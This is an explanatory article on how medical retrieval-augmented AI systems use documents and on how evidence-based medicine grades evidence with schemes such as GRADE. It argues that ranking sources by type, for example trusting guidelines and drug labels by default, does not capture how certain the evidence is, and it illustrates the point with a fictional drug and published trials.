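# Evidence quality grading in medical AI systems, and why clinical guidelines and drug labels are treated as trusted sources

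## How a medical AI system uses documents

Before recommending a treatment, panels of doctors routinely grade the quality of the evidence for it using formal schemes, of which GRADE is the most widely used. Medical AI systems now answer many of the questions these panels consider, such as which drug to give, at what dose, and to whom. A common design pairs a language model with a collection of documents, but many systems of this design do not rate the evidence in those documents. Their builders rely instead on selecting the documents, for instance by including clinical guidelines and drug labels and leaving out material they regard as less reliable.

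### The model and its need for documents

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in reply to a prompt. Its developers train it to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. What it learns about medicine is spread over billions of numerical settings, so a person cannot open a file to check a particular fact. Nobody labels the statements in the training text as true or false, as OpenAI explains in *Why language models hallucinate*. As a result, an LLM can give a fluent, specific and wrong answer, which researchers call a hallucination. In the research paper of the same title, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual training and testing methods encourage such answers by rewarding a guess over an admission of uncertainty.

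*Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine* (Yang, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reviews 251 studies and lists five weaknesses of LLMs that are reasons to use outside documents. An LLM's training data end at some date, so it lacks newer medical knowledge. It can make statements with no factual basis, and readers cannot see where its answers came from. It has no access to a patient's record or a hospital's own protocols, and it may repeat biases in its training text. Documents most clearly help with outdated knowledge, untraceable answers and missing patient or hospital information. They are less clearly a remedy for bias, since the documents can be biased too.

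Medical AI systems usually draw on documents through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system first fetches passages from a document collection, called the corpus, and an LLM then answers from them. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which used Wikipedia as its corpus, split into 21 million passages of 100 words. The paper also showed that replacing the corpus updates what the system can answer without retraining. This is a large part of RAG's appeal in medicine, because an operator can replace a drug label in the corpus the day after a regulator changes it.

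### What the corpus may hold

Suppose a doctor asks whether a woman who is nine weeks pregnant can safely take corvadine, a fictional nausea drug. Several kinds of document might be relevant.

| Kind of document | What it is | What it might hold on corvadine in pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| Case report | A published account of one patient or a handful, with no comparison group | One woman took the drug and had a baby with a heart defect |
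| Cohort study | A study that follows a group of people over time to see how an exposure affects their health | Rates of birth defects among women who took the drug and women who did not |
| Randomised controlled trial (RCT) | A study that assigns patients to treatments by chance | Often nothing, since investigators usually keep pregnant women out of drug trials |
| Systematic review | A study that finds, appraises and combines all studies on one question by a stated method | A pooled estimate from several cohort studies |
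| Clinical guideline | A document in which a panel recommends how to care for patients with a given condition | Advice on when to offer the drug for severe vomiting |
| Drug label | The official prescribing information for a medicine | A section on pregnancy, perhaps with little except animal data |
| Textbook | A survey of a field for students and practitioners | A paragraph on nausea in pregnancy, possibly some years old |

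NIHR Evidence's *Glossary*, from Britain's main public funder of health research, describes the randomised controlled trial (RCT) as the best design for finding out whether a treatment works. When the question is whether a treatment causes harm in pregnancy, the best available study is often a cohort study, because nobody has run an RCT.

In the review by Yang and colleagues, scientific literature was the most common material, appearing in 90 studies, followed by clinical guidelines in 68. Textbooks appeared in 31, and the review did not count drug labels separately. A builder who wants to sort documents by kind can often use existing catalogue data, such as the categories in the National Library of Medicine's *Publication Characteristics (Publication Types) with Scope Notes*, which include case reports, guidelines and several phases of clinical trial. These categories describe the form of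 a publication, so a badly run trial gets the same tag as a well run one.

### From question to answer

Before anyone asks a question, the builders cut each document into passages, and where they cut can affect how well the system answers. Sultana, Moosa and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering*, built a system on medical textbooks and never let a passage end in mid-sentence or run across two sections. In preliminary experiments, they cut at a fixed length instead, and the system did about as well as it did with no documents. If a cut separates "Corvadine is not recommended" from "before the twelfth week of pregnancy", for example, neither half is much use to the doctor.

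Next, a second model, the embedding model, converts every passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The stored vectors form the index. When the doctor's question arrives, the same model converts it as well, and the system compares the question's vector q with each passage's vector d. A common measure is cosine similarity:

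cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Among the studies in which Yang and colleagues could identify the search method, 84% used only vectors. The rest matched words, as an older search engine does, or combined the two methods.

Doctors' questions are rarely worded like the documents that answer them, so some systems rewrite the question before searching. Sultana and colleagues give the example of a long vignette about a seven-year-old with asthma who gets short of breath in his mother's garden in spring. Their system rewrote it as "allergic asthma pollen exposure Th2 IL-4 IgE class switching mediator" and searched with both versions. The question about the pregnant patient might become "corvadine first trimester congenital malformation risk".

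The search returned up to 150 passages. Another model, called a reranker, then reordered them by how well each one matched the question. A reranker processes the question and a passage together, which is slower than comparing vectors but more accurate, because the embedding model had to process each passage before the question was known. The LLM received only the six best passages, within a limit of 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words).

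For corvadine, the six passages might be the pregnancy section of the label, two paragraphs from a guideline on vomiting in pregnancy, the abstract of a cohort study, a case report, and an unrelated passage about corvadine after surgery. The LLM receives these with the question and an instruction to answer from the passages and cite them. It might reply that the drug is an option when other treatments have failed, and cite the guideline.

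On 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the medically trained model that Sultana and colleagues used answered 55.5% correctly without documents and 60.5% with the best version of the pipeline. Prompting the same model to reason step by step, without documents, raised its score to 59.7% but took more than thirty times as long. The models were small enough to fit on a single consumer graphics card, so the scores are a poor guide to how the strongest current systems would perform. An exam with one right answer per question is also a poor test for questions like the one about corvadine, where the research may be limited.

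### Knowledge graphs

Some systems store facts in a knowledge graph instead of storing passages. Each fact is a link between two entities, such as a drug and a disease, so (corvadine, treats, nausea) would be one link. *Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine* (Chandak, Huang and Zitnik, 2023) describes PrimeKG, a large public knowledge graph assembled from 20 existing resources. It has 129,375 entities and a little over four million links. Some of these links connect a drug to a disease it treats, a disease in which doctors should avoid it, or an off-label use, which is one that the regulator has not approved.

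Searching a graph means looking for paths through it. In *KGRAG-Ex* (2025), a system for medical questions, the program matches the terms in the question to entities in the graph, finds the shortest path between them and turns that path into text for the LLM. If there is no path, it uses ordinary passage search instead. For the doctor's question, the terms would be "corvadine" and "pregnancy", and the path might run through an enzyme that the drug blocks and the fetus needs. The method's main advantage is that no single document has to contain the whole chain. A reader can also inspect each link.

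A link in a knowledge graph records only two entities and a relation, so it cannot hold advice such as "Avoid before week twelve unless vomiting is severe and other drugs have failed." *Enhancing LLM Generation with Knowledge Hypergraph for Evidence-Based Medicine* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a hypergraph, in which a single link can join more than two entities and so has room for such conditions. A bare link also doesn't show whether it rests on a trial of thousands or on one patient. *Cite What You Explore* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing graph methods for treating all links alike, whatever the support behind them.

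### Relevance, authority, faithfulness and certainty

People who call a retrieved passage "good" may mean different things. Relevance is whether the passage bears on the question. Authority is the standing of its publisher, which might be a drug regulator, a specialist society or an anonymous website. Faithfulness is whether the answer keeps to what the passage supports. Certainty of evidence is how confident we can be that an estimated effect on a given outcome is close to the true effect. It depends on the underlying studies, which may be several documents removed from the passage the LLM receives.

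An LLM's answer can be faithful to a relevant, authoritative source even when the certainty of the evidence is missing. In an invented example, a national society of obstetricians publishes a guideline that says: "Clinicians may offer corvadine in the first trimester when other treatments fail. Research has shown no increase in malformations." The passage is relevant to the doctor's question, and its publisher has authority. The LLM cites the guideline and faithfully reports that the society supports corvadine as a fallback in the first trimester and that research has shown no increase in malformations.

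Now suppose the research was a report on forty women who took the drug, all of whom had healthy babies, with no comparison group. If 3% of babies have a malformation anyway, forty women taking a harmless drug would all have healthy babies about 30% of the time. If the drug doubled the rate to 6%, that would still happen about 8% of the time. The report is therefore weak evidence that corvadine is safe, and a reader couldn't tell that from the two sentences. The panel may still have been right to recommend the drug, since severe vomiting has its own dangers, but that doesn't answer the doctor's question about safety.

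The search and the reranker score relevance. Authority depends on which documents the builders choose for the corpus. Faithfulness has to be checked in the finished answer, and researchers often omit this check. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a review of 157 health care studies, found that 73.9% of them reported no check that the evidence supported the answer. Only 7.6% tested whether citations were correct. The review's tally of evaluation methods has no entry for the certainty of the evidence in the documents.

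A citation next to a correct answer doesn't prove that the answer came from the source. When none of the fetched passages contained the right answer to a general-knowledge question, Lewis and colleagues' system still answered correctly 11.8% of the time, because the LLM could draw on its own training.

Standard retrieval does not measure how certain the evidence is. Cosine similarity compares the vector of a question with the vector of a passage, and a reranker scores the match between two pieces of text. A study's design and number of patients can affect the score only if the passage mentions them, and even then the score reflects how well the wording fits the question. Vargas and Pedronette (2025), in *Factuality and Transparency Are All RAG Needs!*, write that RAG systems "frequently conflate topical similarity with evidential adequacy". In their example, a standard retriever searching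 for whether lemon cures cancer may favour any text that mentions lemon and cancer, including misinformation, over the results of clinical trials. Their paper is a short abstract with preliminary results, but this part of the argument follows from how the scoring works. The scores are also unreliable as a measure of relevance. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), experts judged only 21.8% of the top sixteen passages relevant.

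A few systems supplement the relevance score. *Med-R²* (2025) gives each retrieved document an evidence level from 1 to 9, with 1 as the most credible. Chen and colleagues attach a support score to every link in their graph. Two fifths of the score depends on how many curated databases contain the link, and three fifths on how closely the link resembles the three best-matching abstracts from PubMed, the main index of medical research. The larger part is another measure of resemblance, so abstracts that closely match a link raise its score whether they describe large trials or single patients.

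## How evidence-based medicine grades evidence

Doctors ranked evidence long before retrieval systems existed, because treatments that seemed sound in theory sometimes harmed patients. The evidence levels that Med-R² assigns to documents come from that practice, which has changed a good deal since it began.

### The CAST trial

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. By the 1980s, cardiologists knew that survivors with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed these beats, and many doctors prescribed them, expecting that this would save lives.

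The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this reasoning. It enrolled only patients whose extra heartbeats could be suppressed by a drug, as measured by a heart monitor, then randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients who took a drug.

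The investigators had already stopped this part of the trial in 1989. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, by Pratt and Moye, describes an interim finding that deaths from disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, were 3.6 times as frequent in patients taking them. A follow-up trial of a third drug, moricizine, also ended early because, as *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial: first CAST ... then CAST-II* explains, patients on moricizine had too many cardiac deaths in the first two weeks and the trial had little chance of showing a long-term benefit.

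Earlier observations had correctly shown that extra beats are associated with sudden death and that the drugs suppress them. But extra beats are a surrogate outcome, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, and in this case the surrogate improved while more patients died. A 1985 document recommending the drugs could have cited sound physiology and accurate heart recordings, so readers needed a way to distinguish that kind of evidence from a trial that counted deaths.

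### From levels to GRADE

In 1979 the Canadian Task Force on the Periodic Health Examination, which had to decide what belonged in a routine check-up, sorted evidence into levels. The top level required at least one properly randomised trial. Next came cohort studies and case-control studies, which compare the past exposures of people with and without a disease. Comparisons between times or places ranked lower, and the opinions of respected authorities came last. The task force graded its recommendations separately, from A (good evidence for including something in the check-up) to E (good evidence for leaving it out).

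Teachers of evidence-based medicine later drew rankings like this as a pyramid. Versions differ, but case reports and expert opinion usually sit near the bottom, cohort studies in the middle, and randomised trials and systematic reviews at the top. The pyramid is easy to remember, and it is easy to turn into software because a program needs only the publication type. But it ranks a careless trial above an excellent cohort study. Murad and colleagues, in *New evidence pyramid* (2016), proposed wavy lines between the layers to allow for such cases. They also took systematic reviews off the top, arguing that a review is a lens for looking at studies, not a better kind of study.

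A pyramid also ranks designs in the same order for every question, even though a randomised trial would be a poor way to find out how common a disease is. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine's 2011 levels therefore have a separate row for each kind of question. For how common a problem is, the best evidence is a current, local survey of a random sample, or a census. For whether a treatment helps, the best evidence is a systematic review of randomised trials, and the lowest level is reasoning from mechanism, which led doctors to prescribe encainide. The Oxford group meant the table as a shortcut to the likely best evidence, and users may move a study up or down based on its quality.

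GRADE, which an international working group began developing in 2000, departs further from the evidence pyramid. It uses study design only as a starting point and grades all the evidence on an outcome together. The official guidance became hard to follow as it grew. In *Why Core GRADE is needed*, Guyatt (2025) describes out-of-date and poorly organised advice spread over 20 years of papers. Core GRADE, a seven-part series in the *BMJ*, was created to fix this by setting out the essentials, and it is the best guide to how the system works now.

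### Rating certainty

Raters first specify the question's population, intervention, comparison and outcome (Guyatt, 2025, *Core GRADE 1*). For corvadine, the question might be whether the drug, compared with no drug, affects the risk of birth defects when women take it in the first twelve weeks of pregnancy. Relief from vomiting would be a separate outcome with its own rating.

They also decide what they want to be certain of. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offers two thresholds, either no effect or the minimal important difference, the smallest change that patients would consider important. The rating then expresses confidence that the true effect lies on one side of the threshold, or that it is too small to matter. This differs slightly from confidence that an estimate is close to the truth, and the difference matters in practice.

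Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty, and evidence from non-randomised studies starts at low certainty because of confounding. People who take a drug often differ from people who don't in age, illness or income, and statistical adjustment may not account for every difference. Raters then consider five reasons to lower the rating.

Risk of bias is the chance that a study's design or conduct has distorted its result. Bias commonly arises when staff can foresee which group the next patient will join, when patients or doctors know who is getting the drug, or when results are missing. Under *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025), raters class each study as low or high risk, then check how much weight the high-risk studies carry in the pooled result. If that share is above roughly 55% to 65%, they normally lower the evidence rating by one level. In a review of azithromycin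 for gum disease, three high-risk trials carried 85% of the weight. The only low-risk trial had 28 patients, too few for the reviewers to rely on it alone.

When sound studies carry a fair share of the weight in a review, raters compare their results with those of the flawed studies. In one review of steroids for pneumonia, steroids shortened hospital stays by one day in the trials at low risk of bias and by 4.4 days in the trials at high risk. The reviewers used only the low-risk trials and did not lower the rating. In a review of colostrum for premature babies, the two groups of trials had similar results, so the reviewers kept all the trials and again did not lower the rating. A study's flaws are less reason to doubt its result when sound studies have similar results.

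Inconsistency means unexplained differences between study results. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) asks raters to consider how far apart the estimates are, how much their ranges of uncertainty overlap, and which side of the chosen threshold they fall on. If most estimates fall on the same side, raters leave the rating unchanged even when effect sizes differ. The paper also advises caution with I², a popular statistic for the share of variation between studies that chance doesn't explain.

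Imprecision is uncertainty due to chance. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies, produces a best estimate and a 95% confidence interval, the range in which the true effect plausibly lies. Raters lower the evidence by one level if the interval crosses their chosen threshold, such as the smallest benefit they consider important. In another review of steroids for pneumonia, the drugs prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 6 to 52. Raters who ask only whether steroids save any lives would not lower the rating, because the whole interval is above zero. From the same data, raters who regard ten lives per 1,000 as the smallest important benefit would lower it by one level, because 6 is below 10, but raters who chose five would not.

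Raters usually lower the rating by two levels when the confidence interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm. They did so for a review of reduced steroid doses for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, where the interval ran from 60 fewer deaths per 1,000 to 36 more. Raters also distrust very large effects from small trials, because later trials often fail to repeat them. They can lower the rating even when the interval looks acceptable if the pooled trials have fewer patients in total than one properly planned trial would need.

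Evidence is indirect when the patients, treatments, comparisons or outcomes in the studies differ from those in the question. Raters judge how likely the difference is to change the size of the effect. Studies that measured extra heartbeats were indirect evidence about deaths, and CAST showed that such evidence can be badly misleading.

Publication bias is the hardest of the five to judge, because raters can't see the missing studies. Guyatt and colleagues describe an investigation of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published and 11 were published as though they were positive. A search of the journals, by a person or a program, would have found 51 trials, 48 of them apparently favourable, and missed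 the 22 unpublished unfavourable ones. Raters therefore look for indirect signs of publication bias, such as a set of small trials that were all funded by industry.

Non-randomised evidence can also move up. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* lists three reasons to raise its rating: a large effect, a dose-response gradient, and remaining confounding that would have shrunk the effect instead of creating it. The last might apply if doctors gave a drug mainly to their sickest patients and those patients still did better than the rest. Core GRADE keeps only the large effect and the dose-response gradient. If the studies have no serious flaws, a relative risk (the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other) above 2 or below 0.5 can raise the rating one level, and one above 5 or below 0.2 can raise it two. The odds of sudden infant death are about 4.5 times as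 high for babies who sleep on their fronts as for babies who sleep on their backs, which would raise the rating one level.

A dose-response gradient means that larger doses of a treatment go with larger effects. A gradient can also appear when one thing doesn't cause the other. Several studies found that people who drank more coffee had pancreatic cancer more often, but smoking was the actual cause, and heavier smokers drank more coffee.

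At the end, each outcome has one of four levels.

| Certainty | What raters believe | Suggested wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is close to the estimate | The treatment improves the outcome |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close, but could be substantially different | It likely improves the outcome |
| Low | The true effect may be substantially different | It may improve the outcome |
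| Very low | The true effect is probably substantially different | We are very uncertain |

Certainty is a continuum, and *Methods for trustworthy nutritional recommendations NutriRECS* describes dividing it into four levels as somewhat arbitrary. A grade also does not establish what is true. The report on forty women who took corvadine would be very low certainty evidence about birth defects, but the drug might still be safe.

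### One review, eight ratings

A review of cholera vaccines shows how the ratings work in practice. Saif-Ur-Rahman, Mamun and colleagues (2024), in *Oral killed cholera vaccines for preventing cholera*, pooled five randomised trials with 462,754 participants in Peru, India and Bangladesh. They published the review through Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews. They express protection as vaccine effectiveness (VE), which comes from the relative risk (RR):

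VE = (1 − RR) × 100%

An RR of 0.63 means vaccinated people caught cholera 63% as often as unvaccinated people, so VE is 37%. These results are for two doses, and their intervals are converted the same way.

| Vaccine | Follow-up | Trials | Participants | VE (95% interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanchol | 1 year | 2 | 241,631 | 37% (15% to 53%) | High |
| Shanchol | 2 years | 2 | 168,540 | 64% (19% to 84%) | Moderate |
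| Shanchol | 5 years | 1 | 54,519 | 80% (74% to 85%) | High |
| Dukoral, some with a booster | 5 months or 2 years | 2 | 16,423 | 76% (35% to 92%) | High |

All of this evidence started with a high rating because the trials were randomised. At one year, the reviewers found no reason to lower the rating for Shanchol. At two years, they lowered it one level for inconsistency because the size of the effect differed between trials and nobody could explain why. Under Core GRADE, which appeared the following year, raters who asked only whether Shanchol prevents any cholera would probably have left the rating at high. *GRADE guidance 36* confirms that the same evidence can get different inconsistency ratings depending on what raters want to be certain of.

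The five-year rating is high partly because there was only one trial, so there were no conflicting trial results to lower it. A second trial might have raised confidence in the five-year figure, or it might have conflicted with the first and lowered the grade. The table also doesn't show that protection doubles with time, because the rows draw on different groups of people and the last row lacks a trial that the others include.

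The high rating for Dukoral is harder to defend. Its two trials had an I² of 96%, which is very high, but the reviewers did not lower the rating. They mention limitations in how the trials were designed or run, which they thought had not affected the result, but they do not explain why they kept the rating despite the variation between trials. One trial followed 14,997 people for two years and found a VE of 61%. The other followed military volunteers for only five months, and it must have found considerably more protection to bring the average up to 76%. The 61% figure is a better estimate of how well Dukoral works over two years than the pooled figure.

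The interval runs from 35% to 92%, so the high rating makes sense as confidence that Dukoral prevents some cholera, but much less as confidence that the true figure is close to 76%. An AI system that retrieved "VE 76%; high-certainty evidence" would probably convey high confidence in the 76% figure.

The review has eight ratings, including four for a single dose of Shanchol. Seven are high and one is moderate. Käypä hoito's *Oral vaccines for preventing cholera* (2024), a summary from the publisher of Finland's national guidelines, gives the whole review a single B, the second of its four grades. It also combines the results, saying that the vaccines appear to prevent 50% to 60% of cholera episodes in the first two years. This is a fair summary for a busy doctor, but for someone asking about the first year after Shanchol, the percentage is too high and the grade is too low.

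A single grade could do more damage when applied to safety. The Cochrane reviewers conclude that the vaccines were safe and well tolerated, and the counts of adverse events were similar in the vaccine and comparison groups. But their GRADE tables cover only cases of cholera, so the safety conclusion has no certainty rating. If a retrieval system stores one grade for the document, it will apply that grade to every sentence, including those about outcomes that nobody graded. Med-R² makes this approximation by assigning one level to each document.

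The quality of a single study is also different from the certainty of the evidence. The 28-patient azithromycin trial was well run, but it could hardly settle anything on its own. Certainty is rated for each outcome using all the evidence on it, so a system that labels individual papers can record at most one of the factors in that rating.

### From certainty to a recommendation

The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) treats certainty and the strength of a recommendation as separate judgements. Certainty does not determine what doctors should do. For example, CAST was a randomised trial with a clear result, and the right response was to stop prescribing the drugs. *Core GRADE 7* explains that a panel makes a strong recommendation when the good consequences clearly outweigh the bad, and a conditional (or weak) one when the balance is less clear.

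Recommendations depend on more than the certainty of the evidence. A form for vaccine committees from the NITAG Resource Center (2020) rates that certainty as moderate to high for cholera vaccines, and also covers whether the undesirable effects are small and how people value the outcomes. For decisions about whole populations, the Core GRADE papers add cost, feasibility, acceptability and equity, according to the summary points reproduced in HIFA's *BMJ: Final papers on GRADE* (2025), a post on a global health forum.

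High or moderate certainty usually supports a strong recommendation, and low or very low certainty usually leads to a conditional one. But *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, from the makers of the guideline-writing tool MAGICapp, describes five situations in which a panel may make a strong recommendation on poor evidence. One is a threat to life. *Paradigmatic situations in which a strong recommendation may be warranted* (2014) gives the example of a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, who is bleeding inside the skull. A panel can strongly recommend plasma or vitamin K, even though the evidence of benefit is weak, because waiting for better evidence could be fatal.

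Some guidelines combine the strength of a recommendation and the quality of its evidence in one grade. In *Chemoprophylaxis, diagnosis, treatments, and discharge management of COVID-19*, 1A marks a strong recommendation based on high-quality evidence, and 1C marks a strong recommendation based on low or very low quality evidence. If an AI system repeats "we recommend" but omits the letter, the doctor cannot tell which quality of evidence supports the recommendation.

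The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening and other preventive care, instead uses one letter grade for both certainty and net benefit (benefit minus harm).

| Grade | Advice | What the panel concluded |
|---|---|---|
| A | Offer it | High certainty of a substantial net benefit |
| B | Offer it | High certainty of a moderate net benefit, or moderate certainty of a moderate to substantial one |
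| C | Offer it selectively | At least moderate certainty of a small net benefit |
| D | Discourage it | At least moderate certainty of no net benefit, or of net harm |
| I | No recommendation | Not enough evidence to judge |

These letters don't rank the quality of evidence. A service can get a C because good trials found a small benefit. In 2022 the task force gave a D to beta carotene supplements for preventing cancer and heart disease, after large randomised trials had found more lung cancer among smokers and other high-risk people who took them. A program that read the letters as a reliability scale would place that evidence near the bottom, although it is some of the strongest in preventive medicine. The Finnish B and the task force's B also mean different things, so a system that collects grades from several publishers has to record which scheme each grade came from.

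### Objections to grading

Raters disagree, as the two cholera vaccines suggest. Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) measured this disagreement in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence of quantitative evidence syntheses*. They had 25 people rate the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between pairs of raters was about 0.3 by impression. With GRADE, it rose to 0.66 among students and 0.72 among members of the GRADE working group. That is a large improvement, though all the raters had just done training exercises and some of the investigators had helped to develop GRADE.

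Reviewers can agree less on the components of a grade, such as risk of bias, than on the grade itself. In their Core GRADE work, Guyatt and colleagues report that studies have found low agreement between people using RoB 2, Cochrane's current tool for judging bias in trials. Review teams also use different thresholds for high risk of bias. One team rated a study high risk if it failed a single item, another required two failures out of seven, and a third required three out of eight. Guyatt and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever establish the right number, because nobody knows how often a risk of bias produces actual bias.

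GRADE's developers acknowledge that the ratings involve judgement. Clarity Research's *Core GRADE*, a page of answers to users' questions, describes them as the "educated, thoughtful gestalts of the people making the ratings". The best defence of the ratings is that GRADE requires raters to give reasons. Because the Cochrane reviewers explained their rating of Shanchol in a footnote, a reader can see why they lowered it by one level and ask why they didn't do the same for Dukoral, which would not be possible if a database listed only the word "moderate". Using software to rate evidence is not an obvious solution, since Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, found too little scepticism about weak findings in all 24 models they tested.

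*Reorientation of the GRADE System*, a reader's letter to the *BMJ*, objects that people often use GRADE to make flawed studies look credible. The Dukoral case shows that a grade can be higher than the evidence deserves. But the letter's complaint is about misuse, and readers would have even less to go on without a grade.

If high certainty means that an estimate is close to the truth, the estimate should change little as new studies arrive, and low certainty estimates should change more. Gartlehner and colleagues tested this in *The predictive validity of quality of evidence grades for the stability of effect estimates was low* (2016). They took outcomes that Cochrane reviews had rated high and prepared 160 documents with evidence of varying quality on them. Professional reviewers graded the documents, and the researchers checked whether each estimate agreed with the one in the Cochrane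 review. Estimates with high grades agreed with the Cochrane estimate less often than people expected, and estimates with low grades agreed more often. The grades scored between 0.56 and 0.58 for separating stable estimates from unstable ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

That is a poor result, but the test had limits. It used a variant of GRADE from the US Evidence-based Practice Centers, and it covered only questions that eventually got high certainty answers, which served as the comparison. This excluded questions on which the evidence stayed weak or later trials kept contradicting each other, where low grades might have performed better. Even so, a grade is more useful as a record of known problems in the evidence than as a probability, so a scoring formula should not convert "high" into a 90% chance of being right.

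Critics also say that GRADE undervalues good non-randomised studies by starting them at low. For some questions, these studies are the only evidence there will ever be. Nobody ran a randomised trial of insulin for diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that was usually fatal before insulin, because the benefit was obvious. GRADE can handle such cases by rating the evidence up. It can also rate non-randomised evidence as high when only treated people can suffer the harm. In a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, 0.85 per 1,000 had a perforated bowel within 30 days. Bowels so rarely perforate on their own that a comparison group would have added almost no information.

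Moderate effects in careful cohort studies are harder to grade and usually stay at low certainty. With another tool, ROBINS-I, raters assess confounding in each study instead of building it into the starting level. Guyatt and colleagues expect the same final ratings either way, which suggests that the low rating reflects confounding more than a prejudice about study design. Cohort studies are often the best evidence available on harm in pregnancy, so all the evidence on such a harm can be rated low certainty. A system that discarded low-certainty evidence would have no evidence to give the doctor who asked about corvadine.

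Evidence about mechanisms is weaker, and CAST is the standard example of why it shouldn't be trusted alone, but graders still need it. Drug developers rely on animal studies before they give a drug to anyone, and *Facilitating healthcare decisions by assessing the certainty in the evidence from preclinical animal studies* discusses how to apply GRADE to these studies. Evidence about mechanisms also helps raters decide whether a result for one group of patients or one product will apply to another.

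The cholera review depends on an inference of this kind. Saif-Ur-Rahman and colleagues note that Shanchol's manufacturer had decided to stop making it by the end of 2023. Euvichol-Plus has the same formula, but the reviewers found no trials that counted cholera cases among people who took it. They consider it reasonable to apply the Shanchol results to Euvichol-Plus because the two vaccines produce similar levels of bacteria-killing antibodies. They are very likely right, since the vaccines use the same strains and procedures. But an antibody level is a surrogate outcome, like an extra heartbeat, and the review's high ratings are for Shanchol.

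## The argument for trusting guidelines and drug labels without grading them

Grading takes a lot of expert time, and a doctor may still ask about an outcome that nobody rated, such as the safety of the cholera vaccines. Many builders of medical AI systems instead use trust by source type, which means accepting a statement because of the kind of document it comes from. They reason that a guideline panel or a drug regulator has already appraised the evidence, so the software doesn't need to.

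Dou and colleagues state this reasoning most clearly. They designed their system for evidence-based medicine, using a hypergraph that can attach conditions to a medical fact. Their paper opens with the principle that medical decisions must rest on high-quality research.

### A system that treats its documents as credible

Dou and colleagues collected 41,504 documents from the web, including 11,024 drug descriptions from a Chinese health website. They describe the other 30,480 as medical guidelines, but took them from UpToDate, a subscription reference work for doctors. UpToDate's articles discuss guidelines and studies, but guideline panels don't issue these articles, so an argument for trusting the panels doesn't automatically apply to most of the corpus.

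The software cut the documents into overlapping slices of 1,024 tokens, and an LLM extracted the contents of each slice under fixed headings. For a disease, the headings were symptoms, causes, diagnosis, treatment and prognosis. For a drug, they were treatment, usage, adverse reactions, contraindications, interactions and precautions. Each extract became one piece of "evidence", for a total of 806,495, or about 19 per document.

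Evidence here means a short text under a heading, not the results of studies, as it usually does in evidence-based medicine. The text might summarise a large trial or one author's opinion. No heading covers study design, number of patients or certainty, so the extract includes a grade from the original document only if the LLM happens to copy it.

When a question arrives, an LLM picks out the medical terms, and the software finds related topics in the hypergraph. The LLM then lists features, the points in those topics that would help to answer the question, and gives each a usefulness score from 0 to 10. Each piece of evidence e gets a weighted average of those scores:

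Score(e) = Σᵢ wᵢuᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(cos(e, fᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(cos(e, fⱼ))

Here uᵢ is the usefulness of feature fᵢ, and the weight wᵢ increases with the similarity between e and fᵢ. Suppose the question is about corvadine in early pregnancy, and the LLM assigns a usefulness of 9 to a feature about first-trimester safety and 3 to a feature about the dose for nausea. A passage with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the safety feature and 0.2 to the dose feature gets weights of 0.65 and 0.35, for a score of 6.9. The report on forty women and a cohort study of forty thousand would get the same score if their passages had similar wording.

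Under the prompt for this step, the LLM can consider the documents "as absolutely credible" and should score their content by relevance. Users can change the scoring rules for each task. When the task is to check a doctor's decisions, the documents that best expose a mistake score highest. This makes sense for catching errors, but it gathers evidence on only one side, and a weak passage against the decision can score as high as a strong one.

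In their limitations section, Dou and colleagues explain why they did not prioritize strict control of evidence quality. They say the guidelines and drug instructions are of high quality because they are "based on physicians' summaries of multiple clinical cases". They still call the lack of strict control a primary limitation and acknowledge that evidence-based medicine includes evaluating evidence as well as finding it.

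### What the tests measured

The team tested two LLMs, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o, with and without the hypergraph. All the tests were in medicine or pharmacy, and the scores are percentages.

| Test | Items | Qwen alone | Qwen with hypergraph | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with hypergraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese medical licensing exam | 3,426 | 90.6 | 89.9 | 83.2 | 84.1 |
| Pharmacist exam | 550 | 90.3 | 90.5 | 84.4 | 87.1 |
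| Questions on patient reports | 202 | 90.0 | 90.7 | 82.7 | 84.7 |
| Detecting errors in a doctor's reply | 2,000 | 71.4 | 72.0 | 67.0 | 67.6 |
| Explaining those errors | 994 | 71.5 | 73.5 | 75.9 | 78.6 |
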